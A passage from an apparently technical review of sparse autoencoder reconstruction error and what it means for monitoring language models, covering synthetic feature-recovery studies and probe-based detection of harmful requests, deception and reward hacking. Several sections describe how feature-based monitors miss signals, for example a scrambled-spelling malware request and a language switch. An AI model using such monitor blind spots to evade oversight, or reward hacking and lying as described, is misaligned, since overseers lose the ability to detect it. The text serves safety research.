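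Path length explains most of this discrepancy. An average path from token to output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graphs and 3.7 in the others. If each step independently avoids the error with the probability given by the completeness score, the expected replacement scores are 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the measured values. So the features miss about a fifth of what matters at each step, and this compounds along the path to produce the 39 percent of influence that runs through error nodes.

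The score also adds up influences that cancel each other. If one error node strongly supports an answer and another opposes it equally, both count in full, although removing both might change nothing. A replacement score therefore measures how much of the explanation is missing, rather than predicting how badly the model would do without the error.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether a perturbation has the same effects in their feature-based model as in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the disagreement grew from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries showed signs of doing slightly worse, so their better reconstruction did not make the graphs more faithful in this respect.

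The most instructive case for safety is one where the method failed. The model refused a request for password-stealing malware that had been disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every node in the graph on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had caused the refusal. Such text is unlike most of the transcoder's training data, but someone trying to get around a safeguard might write it. Features related to refusal were still active at the start of the model's reply, so monitoring them could have detected the refusal even though its cause was hidden in the error.

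### A small component with a large effect

Reconstruction error weights each direction by its variance, but in the concept-swapping experiment described earlier, a component with little variance had most of the effect. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, identified that component with the Jacobian lens, a way to find directions that affect what a model says. They calculate how a small change to an activation h at one layer and token would change the final layer's activation at that token and every later one. Then they average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

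J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "soccer" now or later.

To get a vector for a whole concept, the researchers next recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each concept vector as a sum of 16 lens directions with non-negative weights. This approximation is the small component, which accounts for 6 to 7 percent of the variance.

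To compare the two components, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. While the model was running, they swapped its chosen concept for another. Swapping pure lens directions put the new concept among the top five answers in 88 percent of trials, compared with 59 percent for the small component and 5 percent for the remainder. When they held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in all layers, the remainder's effect fell to zero, so even that 5 percent had depended on later layers writing the concept back into the lens directions.

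This result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words, and the test measures those words. The researchers also rescaled all the perturbations to the same size. A component with 6.5 percent of the variance is about a quarter as long as the full vector, so rescaling enlarged it by a factor of about 3.8 relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore compares the effects of the two directions at equal length, which may differ from their effects at their natural lengths.

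Suppose an output equals 10a + 0.1b, where a has a standard deviation of 0.1 and b has a standard deviation of 10. A change of fixed size has 100 times as much effect along a as along b, although a holds only 0.01 percent of the variance. But typical variations in a and b contribute equally to the output. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proves that, in general, a direction selected by averaging Jacobians can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the activation variance.

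None of this shows that SAEs miss the small component. An SAE that leaves 22 percent of the variance unexplained could entirely omit a component that holds 7 percent of the variance, or reproduce it perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens with SAE features and found that only a small fraction of the feature directions line up with it. Most of the others represent syntax and similar bookkeeping. But Shi and colleagues point out that this comparison concerns individual directions and doesn't test whether the reconstruction recovers the component. A small fraction of a large dictionary might be enough to recover it, since no more than about 25 lens directions are meaningfully active at a time.

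Either result is plausible. A sparse sum with non-negative weights is the kind of structure an SAE can represent. But a component with so little variance contributes little to the training loss, so an SAE can neglect it with little penalty. A direct test would apply the lens to x and to x̂, compare the words it returns, and then repeat the exchange using only the part of each concept that survives in x̂. Lens readouts for open models are public, so a researcher could run the test without access to Claude.

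## Experiments where the true features are known

Researchers can't directly check which true features an SAE has missed in a real language model, because nobody has a list of them. They do have a list when they generate the activations themselves, and an approximate one for small models trained on chess or Othello, where the rules define the board state the model has to track. In these settings, SAEs often miss most of the true features, especially the rare ones, while still explaining most of the variance. But a missed feature doesn't always end up in the dictionary error e, because the SAE can also reconstruct it from directions that match no single true feature.

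### Good reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 true features with random directions. On each sample, feature i fired with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and added its direction multiplied by a random strength near 1. About 20 features fired per sample. The SAEs also had 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, so a perfect solution was possible.

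In the simpler version, every feature fires on one sample in 160. In the more realistic one, each feature's frequency pᵢ is log-uniformly distributed between about three in a million and six in a hundred. A true feature counts as recovered if some direction in the dictionary has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When the true features varied in frequency, all four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features. The other three, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most frequent. BatchTopK limits the number of active features per batch instead of per sample, and Matryoshka also requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own.

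A short calculation shows how an SAE can explain so much variance with so few features. The strengths are all similar, so a feature's variance is nearly proportional to its frequency. The frequencies span 4.3 powers of ten, so the most frequent fraction q of the features supplies about 1 − 10^(−4.3q) of the total variance:

| Most frequent features | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| 7% | 50% |
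| 9% | 59% |
| 12.5% | 71% |
| 50% | 99.3% |

The rarest 1,600 features together supply only 0.7 percent. A feature that fires on one sample in 100,000 supplies about 0.00005 percent.

Rare features are also slow to learn, because an SAE gets information about a feature's direction only when the feature fires. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that suitably rescaling the updates gives rare and common features the same local learning rate. On synthetic data, their method detected rare features better than standard SAEs did. At least part of the shortfall on rare features therefore comes from training rather than a limit on what a sparse dictionary can represent.

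### Where the missed features went

Korznikov and colleagues did not analyse the error vectors, but their figures show that some of the missed features contributed to the reconstruction. The most frequent 9 percent of features supply 59 percent of the variance. An SAE that reproduced only those features, and did so perfectly, would explain 59 percent of the variance, but the trained SAEs explained 71 percent. At least 12 percentage points therefore came from features counted as missed.

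The effect is much larger when all features are equally frequent. In that setting, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. Those three supply about 0.1 percent of the variance, so nearly all the variance the SAE explained came from features it did not recover.

This is possible because 100 dimensions is very few. Take an isotropic noise vector and choose, from 3,200 random directions, the 20 closest to it. Each has a cosine similarity of about 0.28 with the vector. When the 20 are added together, the parts along the vector add up to 5.6, while the unrelated parts partly cancel and reach a length of only about 4.3. With the right scaling, the sum captures

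5.6² / (5.6² + 4.3²) ≈ 63 percent

of the noise vector's squared length. An explained variance of 67 percent is only slightly better than this.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a more extreme case, with 200 SAEs trained on data containing 256 known features. Their reconstruction error was close to its minimum, but they matched only 0.42 percent of the true features and used about ten times as many active features as the data contained. Because so little avoidable error remained, most of the missed features must have been in the reconstruction.

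In such cases, a linear probe on x̂ might still detect a missed feature, although no single dictionary feature would. With synthetic data, a researcher could check this directly by training two probes for each missed feature, one on x̂ and one on e, to predict when the feature fires, and then comparing their accuracy.

Lowering the error can even make the dictionary worse. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger generator with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, some of them arranged in hierarchies like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". Of the five SAE designs, matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time to fit what the previous ones left over, had the best reconstruction but recovered the true features poorly. As the true features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it was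 exploiting these overlaps.

### Random directions on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether standard benchmarks would notice if an SAE's directions were mostly random. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B but kept part of each one at or near its random starting values. In one baseline the decoder's directions never changed, in another the encoder's never changed, and in a third each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160:

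| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probe on one feature | Probe on five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed decoder, covariance of real activations | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed decoder, isotropic | 43% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Fixed encoder, isotropic | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

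The probe columns give the accuracy of classifiers that use only the one or five most relevant features. Causal editing measures whether changing feature strengths can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others. A language model's descriptions of features were also almost as good at predicting when those features fire for the third baseline (0.88) as for the fully trained SAE (0.90).

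A high score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found a related problem on synthetic data. A dictionary that contained 4,096 exact true features and returned their exact strengths ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on a test of removing spurious correlations, as Shi and colleagues report.

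But the near-parity doesn't mean that trained dictionaries are random. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure, and the headline comparison combines one baseline's probing score with another's editing score. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, but with three training runs per condition, this is weak evidence of equality. Shi and colleagues also point out that all the editing scores were close to 0.5 at the other two sites tested, so only this layer is informative about editing. They describe a circuit-level editing test on which fixed random decoders did markedly worse than trained SAEs.

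The reconstruction results are good evidence of learning. By the same calculation as before, 160 directions chosen from 73,728 random ones in 2,304 dimensions would capture about 41 percent of isotropic noise. The fixed isotropic decoder explained 43 percent of the real activations, so it did little better than it could have on noise. The fully trained SAE explained twice as much.

The third baseline is also much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a learned component of length 0.6. If ten active features share that component, it adds up to 6, while their random parts add up to only about 2.5, so about 85 percent of the sum's squared length is learned. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a single constrained direction has almost no chance of matching an arbitrary true feature, but this doesn't rule out several directions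 matching it together.

### When a sparse code keeps the cue and drops the behaviour

Rare features are one way for an SAE to miss behaviour that matters. Another is for a behaviour to vary along so many directions that no single one is strong enough to be worth a feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove a theorem about this. They write the activation during some behaviour, such as step-by-step reasoning, as

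x = a·v + b·g

where v is a fixed direction for a cue that reliably accompanies the behaviour, such as the word "wait". The vector g stands for everything that varies between instances, such as the phrasing and the order of the steps. It is Gaussian, equally variable along m perpendicular directions, and has an average squared length of 1.

The dictionary contains v and all m other directions exactly, so any loss comes from the sparsity penalty alone. The code z minimises

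‖x − Wz‖² + λ(|z₀| + |z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

where the columns of W are the m + 1 directions. Because they are perpendicular, the solution treats each one separately. It reduces the size of every component by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue has one component of size a, but g has m components with a typical size of only b/√m. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length kept from the behaviour is at most

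b² × 2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√m/(2b)

where φ is the standard normal density. For a fixed penalty, this falls exponentially with m.

Suppose a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, so the threshold is 0.1. The cue keeps a strength of 0.9, which leaves 1 percent of its squared length in the error. The loss for g depends on m:

| Directions m | Typical component | Share of g's squared length left in the error |
|---|---|---|
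| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 99.7% |

With 1,000 directions, the cue and the behaviour are equally strong in the activation, but the SAE keeps almost all of one and almost none of the other.

The loss is smaller for TopK, which doesn't shrink the components it keeps. Ma and colleagues prove a similar bound for TopK, but with k = 60 and m = 1,000 the bound exceeds 100 percent, which makes it uninformative. A direct calculation for Gaussian components shows that the 59 largest hold about 31 percent of g's squared length, which leaves 69 percent in the error. In practice the loss would be larger, because other content on the same token would take some of the 60 places.

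The Gaussian assumption is pessimistic, because if the behaviour usually takes one of a few hundred common forms, an SAE could learn a feature for each and lose much less. Ma and colleagues describe the model as a motivation for their experiments, since it covers only an idealised decoding step, not how SAEs train.

The theorem also implies that a linear probe can't use g to tell whether the behaviour is present, even with access to the full activation, because g averages to zero in every direction. Such a probe would have to use the cue, which the SAE keeps. The error becomes useful when the behaviour occurs without its cue. For large m, the length of g is almost constant, so a monitor that measured the length of e within those m directions could still detect the behaviour. The monitor would have to be nonlinear, and whoever built it would need to know the directions.

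The experiments test a different claim, that the features researchers identify as "reasoning features" mostly respond to cues. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that differed most between reasoning and ordinary text, then inserted a few words associated with each feature into ordinary text. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features responded, including weak responses. In the setting with 45 percent, 23 features responded strongly, 6 moderately and 16 weakly.

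For 248 of the features that did not respond, a language model tried to write ordinary text that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. None of the features met the criteria for tracking reasoning itself.

This is consistent with the theorem's claim that cues survive. But the experiments never examine the error, so they don't show that it contains the rest of the reasoning signal. Selecting features by how much they differ between two kinds of text would favour cues anyway, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread across many features. A direct test would remove the cues from reasoning text and compare how well x, x̂ and e distinguish it from ordinary text.

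### Features that are found but stay silent

Even when a dictionary contains the right direction, the encoder may not activate it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied a toy model that stores 22 features in 8 dimensions. Two of the 22 features had a closely matching dictionary direction that never fired when the feature was present in a well-trained SAE, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one. Some of these directions had an absolute cosine similarity of almost exactly 1 with the true feature.

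One cause is that the toy model stores some pairs of features in opposite directions, w and −w. A comparison that ignores sign matches a dictionary feature along w to both, but the encoder passes only positive values, so the dictionary feature activates only for the true feature along w. The true feature along −w goes into the error unless another dictionary feature points along −w. In that case, the reconstruction is fine and the inactivity only means that the comparison picked the wrong match.

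The other cause, mostly in poorly trained SAEs, is competition, when the matching feature is not among the strongest ones that TopK keeps.

Feature absorption is a better-known problem in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with "s" may not fire on "short" if the dictionary has a feature for that word. The information is still in x̂, but a monitor that checks only the general feature would miss it.

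Bal also checked 83 concepts in a published GPT-2 small SAE. Only seven had a matching direction, and one of those was silent. Seven is too few to estimate a rate, but the silent case suggests that the problem isn't confined to toy models. Direction and firing therefore need separate tests. In Chanin's synthetic experiments, directions and firing were most accurate at different L0 values.

### Chess and Othello

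Board games offer a compromise between synthetic data and language models. The activations come from a trained transformer, but researchers can calculate the true state of the board from the moves. Shi and colleagues summarise experiments by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who scored SAEs in two ways. Coverage measures how well the best single feature identifies each board property, such as a knight on a particular square. Board reconstruction combines all the features that reliably indicate a property and predicts the property whenever any of them fires. The results for chess were:

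| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model's activations | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Unlike the language-model benchmarks, this test clearly separates SAEs on a trained model from SAEs on a random one. The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 suggests that many board properties have no single feature that captures them well but can be recovered from several features together. The remaining gap to 0.98 could come from information lost to the error or from the simple rule for combining features. Linear probes on x̂ would help distinguish these explanations.

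The chess results also depend on which squares the test includes. At layer 1, where probes found little information about the board, SAEs still scored 0.52 on board reconstruction. Most of that score came from pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to guess. Leaving those squares out lowered the score to 0.01.

Larger dictionaries did better on the board tests than smaller ones, even when both scored about the same on the usual reconstruction and sparsity measures. A team that chose its SAE by FVU could therefore easily overlook a difference in the properties it wants to monitor.

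### How far the generators resemble real activations

The synthetic data contain only sparse features with fixed directions. They have no curved features or dense signals, so they can't show how much of a real model's error comes from each source. Korznikov and colleagues also use independent features with random directions, which gives a much more even spectrum than those measured in language models.

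The number of dimensions matters even more for where missed features go. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, 20 active features in 100 dimensions can reproduce about 63 percent of pure noise. For a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 16,000 features and an L0 of 60, the same calculation gives about 13 percent. An SAE on a real model is therefore much less able to reproduce missed features by accident, so more of them probably stay in the error.

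The ranking of the designs also differs between studies. TopK did best in Korznikov and colleagues' tests, including their run on SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka did worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test TopK, found that Matryoshka recovered the features best. The two teams used different training settings and different measures of recovery. On real activations, the random baselines came about as close to TopK as to the other designs, and Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's advantage is an artifact of the simplified data. The failure of three of the four designs is therefore better evidence that good reconstruction can hide poor recovery than evidence about the designs themselves.

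SynthSAEBench is more realistic, with correlated and hierarchical features and SAEs that have fewer latents than there are true features. It also reproduces several known patterns from real SAEs, such as reconstructing well while detecting individual features poorly. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that nobody knows the right number of features, or how strongly they should overlap and correlate. Its rarest features have a base firing rate of about one in 2,000 samples, far higher than the rate of some behaviours a safety team would want to catch.

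## Detection studies: what feature-based monitors miss

A team with labelled examples can measure what a monitor loses by using only dictionary features. In one test on Gemma 2 9B, a linear probe on the full activation separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. A probe on the SAE's reconstruction did nearly as well on familiar kinds of prompt, but on unfamiliar ones it scored the harmless request above the harmful one in about one pair in 20. In a lie-detection test on Gemma 2 27B, features did about as well as full activations. The loss therefore depends on the behaviour, and FVU does not bound it.

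### Why a small error can hide a strong signal

A feature-based monitor runs the SAE's encoder on each token and computes a score from the feature strengths. The simplest kind watches one feature, such as one that fires on requests for weapons, and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Others add up several features, with weights learned from labelled examples. A linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ also amounts to a weighted sum of features, because

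w·x̂ = (w·d₁)f₁ + … + (w·dₙ)fₙ + w·b_dec

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ its strength. With enough training data, a monitor that uses every feature should therefore do at least as well as a linear probe on x̂. A linear probe on the full activation computes w·x = w·x̂ + w·e, and the feature-based monitor has no access to the last term.

In an invented case, suppose that unwanted behaviour shifts x̂ by 1 along some direction where ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 1. It also shifts the error e by 0.5 along a perpendicular direction where the standard deviation is only 0.2. If the variation is Gaussian and independent in the two directions, a detector's AUROC (its chance of ranking a bad example above a good one) is

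AUROC = Φ(separation / (√2 × standard deviation))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Input to the detector | Separation in standard deviations | AUROC | Share of bad cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| x̂ | 1.0 | 0.76 | 9% |
| e | 2.5 | 0.96 | 57% |
| Both | 2.7 | 0.97 | 64% |

The error holds about 4 percent of the variance within each class (0.04 out of 1.04). If the behaviour is rare, the FVU is also roughly 4 percent, so the dictionary is excellent by the usual measure.

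A much lower FVU would not necessarily help the monitor. Dividing both the shift in e and its standard deviation by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.96 but reduces the error's share of the variance to 0.04 percent. Conversely, an error with 30 percent of the variance does not hurt the monitor if it has the same distribution on good and bad examples and is unrelated to x̂. FVU adds up variance, whereas a detector relies on the separation between the classes divided by the standard deviation, so a direction with little variance can be very useful to it.

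The example overstates how easy it is to detect a behaviour from the reconstruction error, because it assumes that someone already knows the right direction. A real team has to learn that direction from labelled examples, and rare behaviours have few of them.

### Evidence of training data in the error

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, compared the two parts of the activation on membership inference, which means working out whether a particular document was in a model's fine-tuning data. The researchers split each activation into its reconstruction x̂ and error e and trained separate membership detectors on each.

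In controlled experiments on Pythia models, detectors performed worse on x̂ than on the full activation, and detectors on e recovered much of the lost signal. Detectors on e outperformed detectors on x̂ in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six architecture families. Vector length, document length and the words in the documents did not explain the difference, and a test with shuffled labels showed that chance did not explain it either.

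Those checks might miss differences in subject or difficulty between the documents inside and outside the training set. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open model OLMo 2, warns that such differences can make a membership study appear to succeed. A word-count control should detect a difference in subject but could miss one in difficulty. Randomly choosing which of a set of similar documents to train on avoids both problems.

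Even if the result is sound, membership is very different from deception or harmful intent. Whether a document was in the training data is a fact about the model's history, and a feature representing it would have no obvious use. Membership may only make the model slightly more confident about the next word, with the effect spread over many directions. The trace can also be very faint. In the OLMo 2 study, which tested original training data rather than fine-tuning data, one statistic identified only 48 of 1,982 scientific papers when half the candidates were in the training set. Harmful intent, by contrast, is part of what a request means, and safety training encourages a model to represent it clearly.

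An SAE trained before the fine-tuning would also have had no chance to learn the changes it made. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue in *Feature Drift* that a base model's features stay relevant in its chat version, and SAEs trained on base models do transfer well to chat models. But even when reconstruction is good, a small change in e can carry most of the membership evidence, as in the invented case. Membership is probably close to the worst case for an SAE. The study is good evidence that e can carry information that x̂ largely lacks, but much weaker evidence that this happens for the behaviours a safety team monitors.

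### A deception probe that mostly read the error

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, came closer to a safety task. They applied a published deception probe for Qwen3-8B to code that either solved the intended problem or only hard-coded the answers to the visible tests, a form of cheating known as reward hacking. The probe's score on the full activation was 3.84, of which the reconstruction x̂ supplied 1.00 and the error e supplied 2.84, or 74 percent.

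When Tiwari and colleagues deleted 50 features that contributed to the score, the probe's classification changed for 32.7 percent of reconstructions but only 2.1 percent of full activations. An explanation based on those features would have missed most of what determined the probe's classifications.

However, the fact that e contributes 74 percent of the score does not show how much it helps distinguish honest from dishonest code. If e added about 2.84 to the score of both, it would not help at all. And if the contribution from x̂ differed reliably between the two kinds of code, x̂ alone could still be an excellent detector. Separate AUROCs for w·x̂ and w·e would show how well each distinguishes them. The probe's weights were also chosen for x, and retraining them on x̂ might recover some of the loss. Finally, the SAE came from Qwen Scope, and Delisle and Tan found that Qwen Scope's error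 was enormous on the extreme activations that its developers had left out of training.

The main experiment in the same paper suggests that the reward-hacking result is not typical. It used a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B, and a dictionary of 16,000 features with a normalised error of 0.21, or about a fifth of the variance. Deleting the probe's direction from the activation changed 18.1 percent of the model's true-or-false answers. Deleting 16 features instead changed 12.1 percent, so the dictionary captured this concept fairly well despite its error.

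### Lost evidence and scattered evidence

A monitor that uses a few features can fail for two reasons. The evidence may be in the reconstruction error e, where no combination of features can supply it, or it may be in the reconstruction x̂ but spread over more features than the monitor uses. Comparing a probe on x with a probe on x̂ measures the loss from discarding e, and comparing a probe on x̂ with a probe on a few features measures the loss from using only those few.

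Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made both comparisons in 2025, for harmful requests at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training set had about 4,000 prompts. Some included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Others were harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a question about how many words the text had. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless requests, so a probe that had learned superficial cues should have failed it.

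These are the AUROCs for probes on the full activation and on the reconstruction. The reconstruction AUROCs are calculated from the differences that Smith and colleagues report.

| Input to the probe | New prompts of a familiar kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Reconstruction, original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.998 | about 0.95 |
| Reconstruction, SAE fine-tuned on chats | 0.998 | about 0.96 |

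The reconstruction kept almost everything the probe needed on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from at most one in 1,000 to about one in 20. Testing the monitor only on familiar prompts would have made the dictionary error look harmless.

Smith and colleagues infer that the SAE discards relevant information, which is the natural reading. But x̂ may still contain the information, and the probe trained on it may have learned a cue that doesn't generalize to the new prompts. Training another probe on x̂ with some labelled examples of the new prompts would help distinguish the two explanations. If that probe were nearly perfect, better training data would solve the problem, but more labels wouldn't help if x̂ lacked the information.

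The evidence was scattered across features, and no single feature could fit even the training set. A probe using about 20 features fitted the training set and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse than the full-activation probe on unfamiliar ones. This surprised the team, who had expected a few meaningful features to generalise better than thousands of raw coordinates. They suggest several explanations, including that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, that the dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions, and that the dictionary may represent misleading cues just as well as the real signal.

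### Comparisons across many tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared feature probes with probes on full activations across 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. The feature probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the classes. The study tested whether adding feature probes would help a practitioner who already had five standard methods for full activations and always picked the method with the best validation score.

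Feature probes did not improve performance on average. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Feature probes also did not help with scarce data or unequal classes, and they did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data. Feature probes that read only the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2 percent of tasks. Taking each feature's maximum over the whole prompt raised this to 19.6 percent, but giving the standard methods a comparable way to combine tokens reduced it to 8.7 percent.

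A feature can score well on one test set and still be a poor monitor. A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the text into French, the feature's AUROC fell to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase. The dictionary may well have other features that fire on it, in which case the evidence is scattered across features. A monitor for a dangerous topic could fail in the same way when a user switches languages.

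These experiments don't isolate the dictionary error, since a probe on 128 features can fail for either reason. But they give more evidence against using FVU to choose a monitor. Letting more features fire on each token and making the dictionary wider both lower the FVU, but the first improved the probes and the second hardly affected them. Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the project, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

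Two further papers concern steering, which means changing a model's output by editing its activations. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues in response that SAEs can outperform those baselines. In both, a language model rates how well the edited output expresses a chosen concept. These ratings measure control, so neither result settles how well features work for detection.

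Lie detection gives the most favourable result for features. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four quite different kinds of lie. They also trained probes on half of each test set and scored them on the other half. Those probes read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last response was deceptive. The AUROCs for logistic probes on Gemma 2 27B were:

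| Kind of lie | Trained on other lies: activations | Trained on other lies: features | Trained on the same kind: activations | Trained on the same kind: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is human or an AI | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

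Both kinds of probe mostly failed in the first pair of columns, so comparing them there is not very informative. The second pair is more informative, and the features lost at most 0.03. The dictionary therefore seems to have kept most of the evidence that a probe could use, and a lack of suitable training examples was a much bigger problem than the dictionary error. However, the follow-up question may lead the model to represent its own honesty more explicitly than it did while lying, so a monitor that reads only the original reply could lose more by using features.

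### Full-activation probes and discovery

Defenders of current monitoring methods can argue that dictionary error is a problem only for teams that choose to discard it. A probe on the full activation still receives that error and needs much less compute than a sparse autoencoder. Smith and colleagues recommend such probes for routine monitoring. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model never puts into words. Some newer probes learn which tokens to weigh most heavily, or combine activations from several layers.

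The reply is a good one for behaviour that a team can label, but access to e doesn't help these probes much if they have learned the wrong thing. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that deception probes pick up misleading correlations and raise false alarms on honest responses. The choice of instructions used to train the probe accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance. A single general-purpose probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 when the researchers chose the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results.

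Another defence of dictionaries is that researchers can use them to find concepts nobody thought to label. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of their best features for detecting harmful requests actually responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the probes, so the features contributed to the full-activation probe's near-perfect score.

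Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI text more often ended with a full stop. They could also find the flaw without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where the probe responded most strongly. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single SAE feature did better than an ordinary probe on the mislabelled examples. An unsupervised feature can't learn a labeller's mistakes, which is an advantage when labels are poor.

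Even used together, a full-activation probe and a dictionary will miss a behaviour that nobody has labelled and whose only trace is in the reconstruction error e. The probe can use evidence in e but needs labels, while the dictionary can point to unlabelled behaviour only if some feature responds to it. One plausible candidate is a behaviour that varies along too many directions for a sparse code to keep.

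### Monitoring the error itself

The obvious remedy is to give the monitor both x̂ and e. This can even outperform a linear probe on the full activation x. In the invented case, the two signals were perpendicular, so a probe on x could weight them separately. If they lay along the same direction, the probe could use only their sum, which would have a separation of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.02. Its AUROC would be 0.85, worse than using e alone. A probe given x̂ and e as separate inputs would again reach 0.97.

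The membership study suggests that detectors using the reconstruction error e can work in practice, but there is little comparable evidence that they can detect deception or harmful requests. A joint probe has twice as many weights to learn, and nobody can directly interpret the part from e. It makes sense to report how much accuracy each part contributes, because if e contributes a lot, the feature-based explanation of an alarm is incomplete.

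Running the SAE takes the most computation. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the encoder of a dictionary with 131,000 features takes about 470 million multiplications per token, or roughly 5 percent of what the model uses. With a million features, the share rises to about 40 percent. A linear probe on x takes 3,584 multiplications per token. Once the encoder has run, computing e adds very little computation.

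A monitor could instead measure only the length of e, which requires no labels, but this length varies a lot for benign reasons. Suppose a missing feature is perpendicular to the typical error and 0.3 times as long, so it raises the squared length by 9 percent when it fires. If the squared length ordinarily has a standard deviation of 30 percent, the AUROC is only 0.58.

A monitor could remove some of that variation, because much of it is predictable from x. Subtracting a prediction with an R² of 0.9, close to the best that Engels and colleagues achieved, would reduce the standard deviation to 9.5 percent and raise the AUROC to 0.75, as long as the prediction didn't also include the missing feature's contribution. The monitor would still detect only about 8 percent of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

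The length of the error vector e is probably more useful as a warning that the features are unreliable on a given text. A monitor could then send a prompt like the disguised malware request in the study by Ameisen and colleagues to a different check. But unusual text is often harmless. One of the SAEs that Koriagin and colleagues tested left more than half of the variance unexplained on Russian text, so a fixed threshold could flag people for writing in Russian.

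### Keeping the error when editing features

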